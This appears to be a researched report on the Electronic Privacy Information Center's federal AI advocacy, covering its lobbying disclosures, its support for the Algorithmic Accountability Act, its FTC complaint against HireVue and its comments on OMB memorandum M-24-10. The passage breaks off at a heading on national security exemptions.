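# The Electronic Privacy Information Center's Federal Lobbying and Advocacy on AI

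## What is EPIC, and what do its lobbying disclosures show?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a nonprofit research and advocacy organisation in Washington, D.C., that works on privacy, surveillance and artificial intelligence. It submits comments to federal agencies, sends papers and witnesses to congressional committees, writes to lawmakers, and goes to court. In its federal work on AI, EPIC has supported bills such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to assess the software they use to make decisions about people. It has filed comments on the government's own use of AI with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies. It has also opposed a proposed federal moratorium that would bar states from enforcing their own AI laws.

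### The organisation

Two older groups, the Fund for Constitutional Government and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, founded EPIC in 1994, according to *Electronic Privacy Information Center*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks advocacy groups. EPIC's tax returns give 2001 as the year of formation, presumably because the present corporation was legally formed then, but EPIC marked its thirtieth anniversary in 2024. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts, but the code bars it from backing candidates and limits how much it may lobby.

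EPIC's *Press Kit* says the group accepts no corporate or government sponsorship, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) adds that it has no clients, customers or shareholders. Contributions made up 95% of its revenue in 2024. ProPublica's *Electronic Privacy Information Center*, a digest of EPIC's tax filings, shows that it took in $3.03 million and spent $3.37 million that year, a deficit of about $339,000, after a surplus of about $506,000 in 2023. Revenue varies widely from year to year, but spending has mostly risen and was 56% higher in 2024 than in 2019.

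EPIC had 23 employees in 2024, according to Siviq's *Electronic Privacy Information Center*, another summary of the same return. Pay and benefits came to $2.6 million, roughly 78% of its spending. The money EPIC spends on influencing federal policy therefore likely goes to staff time, much of it lawyers' time.

Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's long-serving president, left the post in 2020. Alan Butler, previously senior counsel, took over that year as executive director and is now also president. Caitriona Fitzgerald, the deputy director and policy director, covers federal and state AI legislation, and Calli Schroeder runs EPIC's AI and Human Rights Program. No published figure shows how much EPIC spends on AI work alone. Its 2024 tax return divides programme spending into consumer privacy ($1.03 million), platform governance ($457,000) and a general category ($1.38 million) in which EPIC describes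 its work on privacy, surveillance and AI policy together.

### Who must register as a lobbyist

Federal law has two systems for disclosing lobbying, and they count different things. The better known, the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), requires organisations above set thresholds to register with Congress and report every quarter. A group that lobbies through its own staff rather than a hired firm must register only if it meets two tests.

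One test is whether a person is a lobbyist, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines as someone who works for pay, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for the organisation on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication with a covered official about legislation, regulations, federal policy or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. Lobbying activities include these contacts, the research and planning that staff do for use in them, and coordination with other people's lobbying.

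Under the other test, an organisation has been exempt since January 2025 if its total lobbying expenses do not exceed, and are not expected to exceed, $16,000 a quarter. The threshold had been $14,000 since 2021 and $13,000 before that, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Threshold Increases by $1,000* (2021). It changes with inflation every four years, and Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025), an explainer for nonprofits, puts the next change in 2029.

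An example in the House guidance shows how much depends on the 20% threshold. Two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. One talks to officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm has no duty to register for that client even if its lobbying income passes the money threshold. Likewise, an advocacy group whose lawyers divide their time between litigation, records requests and policy can spend well over $16,000 a quarter on lobbying without employing anyone who meets the statutory definition of a lobbyist.

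Whether a conversation counts as a lobbying contact also depends on whom the group talks to. Members of Congress and their staff are all covered officials. In the executive branch, the term includes the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, senior officials on the Executive Schedule, certain political appointees and high-ranking officers of the uniformed services. Most career civil servants are not covered. OMB is part of the Executive Office, so a private conversation with its staff about a draft AI memorandum is a lobbying contact, while the same conversation with a career analyst at the Federal Trade Commission is not.

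An organisation that meets both tests has 45 days to register on a form called the LD-1. It then files an LD-2 every quarter and a separate report on political contributions twice a year. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes these steps. The LD-2 reports the quarter's lobbying income or expenses as a single sum, along with the issues and bills lobbied on, the chambers and agencies contacted, and the names of the lobbyists. Even when an LD-2 names an AI bill, it therefore does not show how much of the total was for that bill.

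### Testimony, statements and comments

The LDA has a long list of exceptions to its definition of a lobbying contact, and the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* reproduces them from the statute. Several cover the ordinary work of a group like EPIC, including testimony before a congressional committee, material submitted for the public record of a hearing, written comments in a public proceeding, and articles, speeches and other material distributed to the public. A reply to a Federal Register notice requesting public views is also exempt if it goes to the official named in the notice.

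Congressional testimony and statements for the record are different evidence of influence. A witness testifies at a committee's invitation, and members can ask questions and test the answers. An invitation is therefore at least a small sign that somebody on the committee wanted to hear from EPIC. A statement for the record is a letter or paper that an organisation sends to the committee for a hearing. The organisation does not need an invitation to appear, and nobody has to respond, so the statement shows only what EPIC wanted the committee to read.

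Coalition letters are harder to classify. A letter urging senators to vote against a bill appears to be a written lobbying contact. The exception for publicly distributed material might cover an open letter, but it is unclear from the wording whether the exception still applies when the signatories also send the letter directly to members' offices.

Under the House guidance, an exempt communication still counts as a lobbying activity if it supports another communication that does qualify as a contact. Suppose EPIC's staff spend a week on an agency comment, a written response to an agency's public request for views, intending from the start to use it in a private meeting with White House officials. Some or all of that week could then count towards the 20% test and the quarterly expenses. If they only file the comment in the docket, that time does not count.

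### What the tax return counts

The other system is part of the tax code. Charities report their lobbying on Schedule C of their annual return, the Form 990. EPIC has made a 501(h) election, which means that a spending formula limits its lobbying, instead of a vaguer rule against lobbying as a "substantial part" of its activities.

Schedule C separates spending to influence a legislative body (direct lobbying) from spending to influence public opinion on legislation (grassroots lobbying). The tax definition covers state legislatures as well as Congress, while the LDA excludes both state and grassroots lobbying. If an EPIC lawyer spends a day persuading a state legislator to back a privacy bill, the cost therefore counts toward the Schedule C total but not the LDA total. A private talk with OMB staff about a memorandum can be a lobbying contact under the LDA, but its cost stays off Schedule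 C because a memorandum is not legislation. A comment filed with an agency on a proposed rule normally counts toward neither total.

Under the statute as published by GovInfo, charities that register under the LDA may report lobbying expenses using tax-based estimates if they notify Congress and use the method for the whole calendar year. Their LD-2 expenses then include state and grassroots lobbying, which they may not subtract. Congress evidently knew that the tax and LDA definitions would differ, since it ordered the Comptroller General in the same provision to report on the differences by March 1997.

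### What EPIC reported

EPIC's 2023 return gives its lobbying totals for four years. The table shows them alongside the limit under the 501(h) formula and EPIC's total expenses, which come from ProPublica's digest.

| Year | Lobbying spending | 501(h) limit | Share of limit | Share of all expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83,013 | $254,095 | 33% | 3.9% |
| 2021 | $77,314 | $254,095 | 30% | 3.6% |
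| 2022 | $73,924 | $278,979 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 2023 | $118,551 | $287,189 | 41% | 3.6% |

The limit depends on how much a charity spends on its exempt purposes, which for EPIC was $2,743,784 in 2023. A charity may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above $1.5 million, up to a total of $1 million. The first three bands allowed EPIC $225,000, and 5% of the remaining $1,243,784 added $62,189, for a limit of $287,189. EPIC used about 41% of that. It would have faced a tax on any spending over the limit, but it did not come close in any of these years.

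EPIC spent all of its 2023 lobbying money, $118,551, on direct lobbying. The limit for grassroots lobbying is a quarter of the overall limit, or $71,797. If the $118,551 had been grassroots spending, EPIC would have had to report an excess, but it reported zero.

EPIC's lobbying spending rose by 60% between 2022 and 2023. Some of the rise reflected a turn towards lobbying, but 2022 was a low year, and as a share of EPIC's budget, spending in 2023 only returned to its 2021 level. Schedule C does not require an electing charity to name bills or subjects, so the rise cannot be attributed to AI. It could as easily reflect work on consumer privacy bills, surveillance law or state policy. Siviq's data confirm that EPIC lobbied in 2024 but give no amount. If EPIC calculated its lobbying limit as it had the year before, the limit for 2024 would have been about $293,000.

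### The missing LD-2 reports

Web searches turn up no Lobbying Disclosure Act filing with EPIC as registrant or client, and no profile of it on OpenSecrets, a site that compiles lobbying data. Without such filings, there are no quarterly amounts, bills, agencies or lobbyists' names to report for 2019 to 2025, and no first mention of AI to identify. A 2024 *Lobbying Report* that could be mistaken for EPIC's belongs to another group, at 30 Ritchie Avenue in Silver Spring, Maryland. EPIC's office is on New Hampshire Avenue in Washington.

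This is weak evidence that EPIC never filed. The official collection, *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports*, has its own search tool, and general search engines may index only part of it, so a filing could exist without appearing in their results.

These figures don't establish that EPIC broke the rules. Spread evenly, the 2023 total comes to about $29,600 a quarter, more than twice the $14,000 threshold at the time, and the 2022 total comes to about $18,500. But an unknown part of that money may have paid for state lobbying, which the LDA doesn't cover. The tax return also doesn't show whether anyone met the separate 20% test. The whole 2023 sum is roughly half of one senior employee's annual pay and benefits. One person might account for nearly all of it, or a dozen might share it with none of them near 20%. Only internal time records could settle the matter.

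Registration is not unusual in this field. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group with overlapping interests, appears in the federal lobbying filings that ProPublica compiles. This shows that a civil-liberties group can meet both tests, but not whether EPIC ever has.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has published counts of AI lobbyists based on LDA reports, so an organisation without an LD-2 is left out however many comments it files. The $118,551 EPIC reported on Schedule C cannot fill that gap, because it is a sum of money covering every subject and level of government, while Public Citizen counts people who report federal work on AI. The Schedule C figure gives only a rough sense of scale. In 2023, EPIC spent less on all its state and federal legislative work than many organisations pay a single experienced lobbyist.

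Most of what follows therefore relies on EPIC's agency comments, its testimony and statements to Congress, and the coalition letters it has signed. These documents have dates and addressees, and they state what EPIC asked for, often including the wording it wanted in a bill or memorandum. Schedule C gives none of these details. But the documents cover only EPIC's public advocacy, so they leave out contacts such as phone calls to committee staff. They also don't show whether EPIC was responsible when one of its requests became law, since many others may have backed the same request.

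## What has EPIC asked Washington to require of companies that use automated decisions?

EPIC wants companies to show that an automated decision system works and does not discriminate before they use it on the public. Such a system can be a machine-learning model, a simple scoring formula, or any other software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people. EPIC has asked for this requirement in Congress, mostly by backing the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

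### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

EPIC says it has supported the Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019, and it endorsed the latest version in September 2025. The bill, sponsored by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, would direct the FTC to write rules requiring large companies to study the effects of their decision systems and report to the agency.

A company counts as large if it has more than $50 million in annual receipts, more than $250 million in equity, or data on more than a million people, according to Legisletter's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, an unofficial summary. PolicyRisk's summary also lists a lower threshold, $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity, for firms that supply systems to those larger companies. A small landlord who buys tenant-screening software would therefore have no obligations under the bill, but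 the software's maker might if it also sells to large landlords.

The duties apply to "critical decisions". The Senate text of the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* defines these as decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to certain goods and services, or on their cost or terms. EPIC lists education, employment, utilities, finances, health care, housing and legal services among these goods and services. The bill still covers a company when a human makes the final choice, such as a manager who picks from an algorithm's ranking of applicants, because it applies to any computed result that "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment".

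Suppose a large lender wants to replace its loan officers' judgement with a scoring model. Its impact assessment would first describe the old process, any known harm it caused, and the reasons for changing it. The lender would consult its own staff and outside groups, such as representatives of affected borrowers, and record which recommendations it rejected and why. It would test the model before launch and in real use, compare the results, and check whether performance differed by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics. It would document where the data came from and whether people had consented to its use. It would examine whether applicants get notice, can opt out or appeal, and can learn which factors would have changed the result. It would list the likely harms, what it did about them, and why it left any unaddressed.

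Most of these duties apply only "to the extent possible", and a company may record that a step was infeasible and explain why. The FTC's rules would also require companies to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" likely serious harms. The bill does not prohibit a company from using a system that performs badly in its assessment.

The company would keep the full assessment and send the FTC a summary before deployment and another every year. The FTC would publish overall trends and a searchable repository. A rejected borrower could look up the lender there and find what decision its model is used for and how to contest that decision. The bill does not require the repository to include the results of the lender's bias tests.

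The FTC could treat a violation as a breach of one of its trade rules, and state attorneys general could sue in federal court. The bill gives individuals no right to sue, though it leaves state and local laws in place. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that.

The 2019 version covered "high-risk automated decision systems", which the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, described as including systems that posed a "significant risk" to privacy or security. Coverage under the 2025 version depends instead on the kind of decision the system feeds into. The 2019 bill also let companies choose whether to publish their assessments and had nothing like the repository.

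No version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act has become law. The 2019 House bill had 32 sponsors, all Democrats, and died in a subcommittee, according to *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), a page on the bill-tracking site LegiScan. LegiScan shows that the Senate companion had two sponsors and died in the Commerce Committee. The sponsors tried again in 2022 and 2023 without success. Wyden introduced the current Senate bill in June 2025 with seven Democratic cosponsors, and Clarke introduced the House version that September. LegiScan lists the Senate bill as pending in the Commerce Committee and the House bill, with 31 sponsors, all Democrats, as pending in Energy and Commerce. Support in the Senate has grown since 2019, but the House bill still has no Republican sponsors and no more Democratic sponsors than it had then.

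The Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2025) listed six organisations as endorsers, including EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America, whose AI director, Ben Winters, had worked on the same subject at EPIC.

EPIC's requests to Congress on commercial algorithms predate the bill. In 2017, before a hearing on how companies' algorithms affect consumers, EPIC warned the committee in a written submission that many organisations were making decisions with techniques they did not understand. It asked for "algorithmic transparency", its main demand of companies at the time.

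### The HireVue complaint

While the first version of the bill was before Congress, EPIC tried to get similar results from the FTC under existing law. On 6 November 2019 it filed a complaint about HireVue, a Utah company whose software scored job applicants from video interviews and online games. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the software collected "tens of thousands of data points" from an interview and used them to rate traits such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence". HireVue said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a score. Applicants could not see their scores or the logic behind them.

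EPIC argued that HireVue had deceived applicants by denying that it used facial recognition. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) relies on the FTC's definition of facial recognition, which includes software that reads expressions from the geometry of a face. But HireVue's full statement denied both using facial recognition and tracking facial features "for identity recognition purposes". If that phrase applies to both denials, HireVue was denying only that it identified people. The company made this defense in The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019).

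EPIC also argued that HireVue's practices were unfair. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. EPIC said that applicants lost privacy and job opportunities, that they could hardly avoid a system used by about 700 employers, and that HireVue had not shown its scores were valid. It added that HireVue had violated AI principles adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and endorsed by the United States. The FTC may consider public policies like these as evidence, but the Act does not let it make them the main basis for finding a practice unfair.

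EPIC's unfairness argument faulted HireVue for failing to prove that its scores were accurate and unbiased, but in an enforcement case the FTC has to prove the injury. Because the algorithm was secret, EPIC had little direct evidence that the scores were wrong or biased.

EPIC asked the FTC for an investigation and an injunction. Bloomberg Law reported that EPIC wanted HireVue to stop scoring applicants and publish its algorithm, and that the FTC confirmed receiving the complaint. On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced that it would stop analysing faces, saying the technology "wasn't worth the concern". It continued to analyse speech, intonation and behaviour. EPIC welcomed the change but reported no FTC ruling. The complaint probably added to the public pressure that HireVue acknowledged, but HireVue did not publish its algorithm or stop scoring applicants.

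EPIC has filed similar complaints about companies other than HireVue. In 2017 it complained about Universal Tennis, which used a secret formula to rate players, including children under 13. In February 2020 it complained about Airbnb's "trustworthiness" scores for guests.

### The request for a general rule

On 3 February 2020 EPIC asked the FTC for a rulemaking on commercial AI under section 18 of the FTC Act, which lets the agency define unfair and deceptive practices in advance. A rule against using untested systems could close the gap in the HireVue complaint, because the FTC would no longer have to prove in each case that the practice was unfair.

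EPIC's *Petition for Rulemaking Concerning Use of Artificial Intelligence in Commerce* asks for a rule requiring accountability, transparency and fairness, but does not propose wording for it. The petition objects to secret profiling, biased systems, and decisions that companies do not explain. Its examples include HireVue, Airbnb and Clearview AI, which built a face-search tool from billions of images collected without consent. EPIC also argues that a rule would give companies fair notice of what the law forbids.

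To start such a rulemaking, the FTC needs reason to believe that the unfair practice is "prevalent". EPIC cited a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 37% of businesses used some form of AI. It also cited polling by the Pew Research Center in which 57% of the public found automated résumé screening unacceptable and 67% said the same of automated job interviews. These figures show that AI was common and that many people disliked some uses of it, but not that unfair uses were prevalent. EPIC's stronger evidence was a government study of facial recognition software that found false matches up to 100 times more likely for non-white people than for white people, but the study covers only that technology.

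The FTC confirmed that it had received EPIC's petition but declined further comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence, EPIC Petition Says* (2020). The next month EPIC asked the White House, which was drafting guidance on how agencies should regulate private-sector AI, to prohibit secret profiling and "unitary scoring", the use of one general-purpose score to judge a person. In April 2021 the FTC published a blog post that warned businesses about biased AI but created no new duties. EPIC mentioned its own complaint and petition when it reported on the post.

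In August 2022 the FTC began a much broader rulemaking on "commercial surveillance", the business of collecting and profiting from information about people. The FTC asked 95 questions in its opening notice, some about automated systems and discrimination. EPIC responded that November with Baumohl, Bernstein and colleagues' *Disrupting Data Abuse* (2022), about 230 pages of comments.

EPIC asked the FTC to declare it unfair and deceptive to use an automated decision system without first showing that the system is effective, accurate and free from impermissible bias. Companies would have to disclose a system's logic, inputs and training data in understandable language, and publicly back up their claims about it. EPIC also wanted bans on emotion recognition and on one-to-many facial recognition, which searches for a face among many stored ones. These requests go well beyond the Algorithmic Accountability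 Act, under which a company could document a poor result, try to reduce the harm and keep using the system.

The comments support these requests with cases from schools, housing and lending. In one case, exam-monitoring software flagged a Florida teenager for looking away from her screen, and she received a zero. The comments also cite a study of large public universities in which risk-scoring software rated Black students high-risk at up to four times the rate of white students.

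According to EPIC's *FTC Rulemaking on Commercial Surveillance & Data Security*, the FTC would still have to notify Congress, publish a proposed rule with an economic analysis, take more comments, hold hearings with cross-examination if anyone asked for them, and vote on a final text. Companies that knowingly broke the rule would then face penalties of up to $46,517 per violation. Without a rule, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence.

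The FTC never proposed a rule. Privacy Daily's *FTC Moving Forward With Trump-Compliant COPPA Rule* (2025) reported in March that the agency had shelved the broad privacy rule, although the FTC still called it a "potential" rule in its September agenda. In January 2026 the head of its consumer protection bureau, Chris Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026). In December 2025 the agency had also set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant it had accused of helping users produce false reviews, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026).

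### What EPIC regards as a strong law

In June 2024 EPIC published Kara Williams's *AI Legislation Scorecard*, a checklist for state and federal bills. Its ten groups of criteria cover definitions, baseline requirements, discrimination, banned uses, data minimisation, transparency and accountability, data security, unfair practices, individual rights, and enforcement.

Many of the criteria are strict. A bill should prohibit algorithmic discrimination outright, since a duty to take care is "not sufficient". Independent auditors should examine systems at least once a year, and a company that finds signs of bias should stop using the system until it fixes the problem. People should be able to opt out and have a human decide, without ending up worse off. Companies should not make consequential decisions with systems they cannot explain.

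The scorecard has no points or weights. It marks a few items as a "bonus" but gives no way to weigh a missing ban against a good audit requirement. Readers can use it to see where a bill falls short, but two readers could rank the same bills differently. The table applies the scorecard's main enforcement criteria to the 2025 Algorithmic Accountability Act.

| Enforcement criterion | What the 2025 bill provides | Met? |
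|---|---|---|
| Private right of action, with statutory damages | None | No |
| Enforcement by an attorney general or agency | FTC and state officials | Yes |
| Explicit power to order deletion of algorithms and forfeiture of profits | No explicit power; the FTC's existing powers apply | No |
| No grace period to fix violations that investigators or consumers find | No grace period | Yes |
| Regulators and consumers can sue both developers and deployers | Regulators can, if the company is large enough; consumers cannot | Partly |
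| No preemption of stronger state or local laws | Leaves them in place | Yes |
| Rulemaking authority | The FTC must write rules | Yes |
| Money and staff for enforcement | Authorises funds, at least 50 technology staff and 25 more for enforcement, but appropriates no money | Partly |

EPIC thus endorsed a bill that lacks a private right of action, the first item on EPIC's enforcement list. The endorsement makes sense if EPIC sees the bill as a minimum, because states could still pass laws that let people sue. In January 2025, EPIC urged a working group of state lawmakers to include that right in their own AI bills.

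### Objections and replies

The Center for Data Innovation objected in 2019 that the Algorithmic Accountability Act defined high-risk systems too broadly, and said Congress should study the problem before legislating. The bill's later focus on critical decisions partly answers this objection, but its definition of a decision system is still broad enough to include a spreadsheet formula. EPIC wants a definition this broad. Williams's scorecard says definitions should be based on what a system does and should cover simple automation as well as sophisticated models. That is reasonable from the point of view of a rejected tenant, who is harmed as much by a simple formula as by a complex one. It also means more paperwork for companies, which the bill limits mainly by exempting smaller firms and excusing steps that are not feasible.

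The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) warned the FTC that a rule could put the benefits of automated systems at risk, including fraud detection, better health outcomes and "financial inclusion by using expanded datasets". In its own comments to the FTC, EPIC criticised this use of data in lending. It cited Upstart, a lender that used such "alternative data" and, by EPIC's account, charged higher interest rates to people who had attended historically Black colleges. Both could be right, since extra data can help borrowers with little credit history and still penalise others for where they studied. EPIC argues that a company claiming such benefits should have to demonstrate them first.

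The Chamber also argued that an economy-wide rule on algorithms would exceed the FTC's powers. It cited the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. EPIC replied that the FTC Act already lets the agency define unfair practices by rule, and that the injuries it may address include discrimination and loss of privacy. No court has had to decide, because the FTC never issued the rule. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would largely remove the Chamber's objection by ordering the FTC to act.

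Businesses commonly object that private lawsuits invite large class actions over minor breaches, because people can collect statutory damages without proving the size of their loss. The scorecard's one concession to this objection is a grace period for companies to fix violations they discover through their own testing. The FTC's recent retreat strengthens EPIC's case for private lawsuits. If only officials can enforce a law, its force depends on who holds office, and in early 2026 the federal officials in charge did not want to write AI rules.

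EPIC has a weaker answer to doubts that impact assessments reduce harm. Its FTC comments describe harm from systems that EPIC considers untested or poorly tested, but they do not show that a required assessment would have prevented it. HireVue said it did test its software for bias, but EPIC still considered the product unproven. The scorecard's independent audits and duty to stop using a failing system address that problem, but the Algorithmic Accountability Act requires neither. The bill would require the FTC to publish lessons from companies' assessments every year, but the first report might not appear until five years after the bill became law.

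## What rules has EPIC sought for the government's own use of AI?

EPIC wants federal agencies to tell people when software helps make decisions about them, explain how it works, and stop using it if it does harm. In 2018 it asked Congress to add these requirements to existing privacy and records laws. In 2023 it made many of the same requests to the Office of Management and Budget, which could act without a vote in Congress.

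### The 2018 proposals

Before a hearing in June 2018, EPIC (2018) told the House Science Committee that Congress should oversee the use of AI and require algorithmic transparency, particularly in government systems that process personal data. It asked Congress to amend the E-Government Act to make agencies disclose the "logic" of algorithms that profile individuals.

The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to publish a privacy impact assessment before they build or buy technology that handles identifiable information. The assessment describes what information an agency collects and how the agency uses it, but it does not have to explain how a program turns that information into a score.

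In a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee that August, EPIC (2018) said the amendment would require an agency to complete an "Algorithmic Fairness Assessment" whenever it developed or began to rely on a decision tool that used personal information. A customs agency that used a program to rate travellers' risk, for example, would have to disclose the reasoning that produced the ratings.

EPIC also wanted to amend two other laws. It wanted the Privacy Act to require agencies to publish a notice of each such tool and to let anyone affected by a decision made with one request an explanation. It wanted the Freedom of Information Act to stop agencies from withholding the tools as trade secrets, a protection vendors often claim.

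EPIC drew its examples from its own lawsuits. It had obtained documents from Customs and Border Protection about secret tools that assigned risk assessments to travellers. It had also sued for records of a Homeland Security programme meant to detect "malintent" from physiological and behavioural signals. EPIC said the programme collapsed once it became clear it would not work.

### The National Security Commission on AI

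In its Senate statement, EPIC also complained that the White House was making AI policy in private. The charter of the White House's new Select Committee on AI named only the private sector as a source of advice. In 2019, EPIC sued over a similar complaint against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence.

EPIC sought the commission's records under the Freedom of Information Act and access to its meetings under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many advisory bodies to meet in public. A federal district court in Washington ruled in December 2019 that the Freedom of Information Act covered the commission, and in June 2020 that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did too. The rulings let the public see how the commission reached its advice, but they did not limit how agencies used AI.

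### The comment on OMB's draft

In November 2023, OMB published a draft memorandum on agencies' use of AI, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required. EPIC responded on 5 December with the *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023). It praised the draft's provisions for impact assessments, independent evaluation, public notice and a right to opt out in favour of a human, and asked OMB to tighten them. In a short summary of the comment, EPIC (2023) grouped its requests under enforcement, impact assessments and inventories, data management, adoption for defined needs, and national security.

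OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March as memorandum M-24-10. Its main requirements apply to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. A system is rights-impacting if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights, opportunities or access to services.

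An agency that used a model to flag benefit claims as fraudulent, for example, would have to assess the model's purpose, data and risks, test it in realistic conditions, and have officials who had not helped develop it review the results. It would also have to check for disparities between demographic groups, monitor the model in use, and notify people whose claims were flagged, though it could delay notice during an active investigation. An agency that had not met these requirements by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the model unless it obtained an extension or granted itself a waiver.

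OMB received 208 submissions on the draft. It explained its decisions in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which refers to "commenters" without naming them. The table compares EPIC's main requests with the final text. Where OMB made a change, other commenters had often asked for something similar.

| EPIC's request | What M-24-10 provides | Outcome |
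|---|---|---|
| Make budget approval depend on compliance | No such condition | Refused |
| Disclose waivers and the reasons for them | Public summary of each waiver, with its justification, where law and policy allow | Mostly met |
| Require a basic assessment of every AI system | Full assessments only for rights- and safety-impacting AI | Refused |
| Add detail to impact assessments | More on data preparation, but no general duty to document a system's logic | Partly met |
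| Put assessments, test results, contracts and incident reports in inventories | Inventories cover risks and how agencies manage them | Mostly refused |
| Ban emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, social scoring and one-to-many facial recognition | No bans, but extra safeguards for some biometric uses | Refused |
| Limit personal data to what is necessary | Agencies document that data is relevant and useful | Refused |
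| Remove language that promotes AI for its own sake | Most of the language remains | Mostly refused |
| Cover systems with both security and civilian uses | No explicit rule for them | Refused |

### Enforcement

EPIC doubted that agencies would obey a memorandum that carried no penalty. It pointed to the FBI, the Census Bureau and the Postal Service, which it said had each failed to conduct and publish privacy impact assessments when required. It therefore asked OMB to tie budget approvals to compliance and to proof that agencies were directing dedicated funds "directly and solely toward AI risk management".

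OMB repeated that phrase almost word for word in describing the request, which suggests that someone there had read EPIC's comment closely. It then rejected the request, saying it was neither necessary nor appropriate to commit in advance to consequences that the relevant statutes and orders did not specify.

EPIC did better on waivers. The draft let an agency's chief AI officer excuse a system from the required practices and report the waiver to OMB. In the final version, the officer must also certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB said it made these changes because commenters thought the officers had too much discretion. However, the officers still grant the waivers and need no outside approval.

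### Assessments and inventories

EPIC feared that agencies would avoid the strict rules by classifying systems as low-risk. It gave the example of software that sends notices to benefits applicants. The software does not decide who qualifies, but a late or mistaken notice can cause someone to miss a deadline or an appeal. EPIC wanted agencies to record the purpose, limitations, data and human oversight of every system, including those classified as low-risk.

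The E-Government Act gives OMB broad authority over the contents of privacy impact assessments, so EPIC argued that OMB could add questions about AI to them without new legislation. This would have achieved part of what EPIC had asked Congress for in 2018, but M-24-10 left the assessments as they were.

OMB also declined to extend the memorandum to all automated decision systems, saying that some do not use AI. Young's memorandum excludes software whose behaviour depends only on rules written by people, so a hand-written formula for ranking housing applicants would be exempt, but a simple machine-learning model for the same job would be covered. EPIC's 2024 scorecard for AI bills would cover both.

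Agencies had been publishing inventories of their AI since a 2020 executive order, but EPIC found that they lacked detail. The Department of Health and Human Services gave each system's name, the responsible office and a 200-word summary, while the Department of Energy's inventory had many blank entries. EPIC asked for six kinds of information: risk classifications, waivers, impact assessments, development and procurement records, results of ongoing testing, and incident reports.

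M-24-10 requires agencies to identify which systems affect rights or safety and to describe the risks, but not to publish the underlying assessments. OMB replied that stricter disclosure rules could conflict with existing limits on releasing law-enforcement, classified, personal and deliberative material. That is a good reason to redact some documents, but it does not explain why agencies should not publish the rest by default.

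EPIC argued that some uses should be prohibited because the systems are harmful by nature and testing could not fix them. Emotion recognition, for example, assumes that facial expressions reliably reveal feelings, which EPIC said research had repeatedly disproved. OMB preferred to judge each use by its risks and benefits. However, it added one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces to the uses it presumes to be rights-impacting, and it recommended that agencies check the accuracy of biometric systems before buying them.

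### Data minimisation

EPIC proposed barring agencies from collecting, buying or transferring data for AI unless this was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to a lawful purpose that benefits the people concerned. The use of children's data, or of data on characteristics such as race, sex and age, would have to be "strictly necessary".

The final memorandum instead has agencies assess how the data is relevant and whether they can reasonably expect it to be useful. That standard is much easier to meet. An agency building a fraud model could plausibly say that almost any financial record might be useful, but it would struggle to show that it needed them all.

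A strict limit could also make bias harder to find. To learn whether a model makes more mistakes about one racial group than another, an agency usually needs to know or estimate people's race. Some commenters told OMB that agencies lacked this information, while others opposed collecting more of it. OMB decided to have agencies use data they could already readily access. EPIC's wording might allow data collection for bias tests, since these serve the people tested, but an agency would have to show the data was strictly necessary.

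### Adoption for defined needs

EPIC objected to passages in the draft that treated wider use of AI as a goal. It wanted OMB to delete or rewrite the instructions for agencies to remove "barriers" to AI and look for beneficial uses of generative AI. It also proposed that chief AI officers advocate for specific projects that fit their agency's mission, instead of promoting AI in general.

OMB kept most of this language. Chief AI officers must still advocate "the opportunities and benefits of AI", and agencies should still look for uses of generative AI. One passage that EPIC quoted as referring to barriers to "the use of AI" now refers to "the responsible use of AI". OMB pointed out that the draft already directed agencies to decide from evidence whether AI suited a task. Under the final version, agencies also should not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks.

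### National security exemptions

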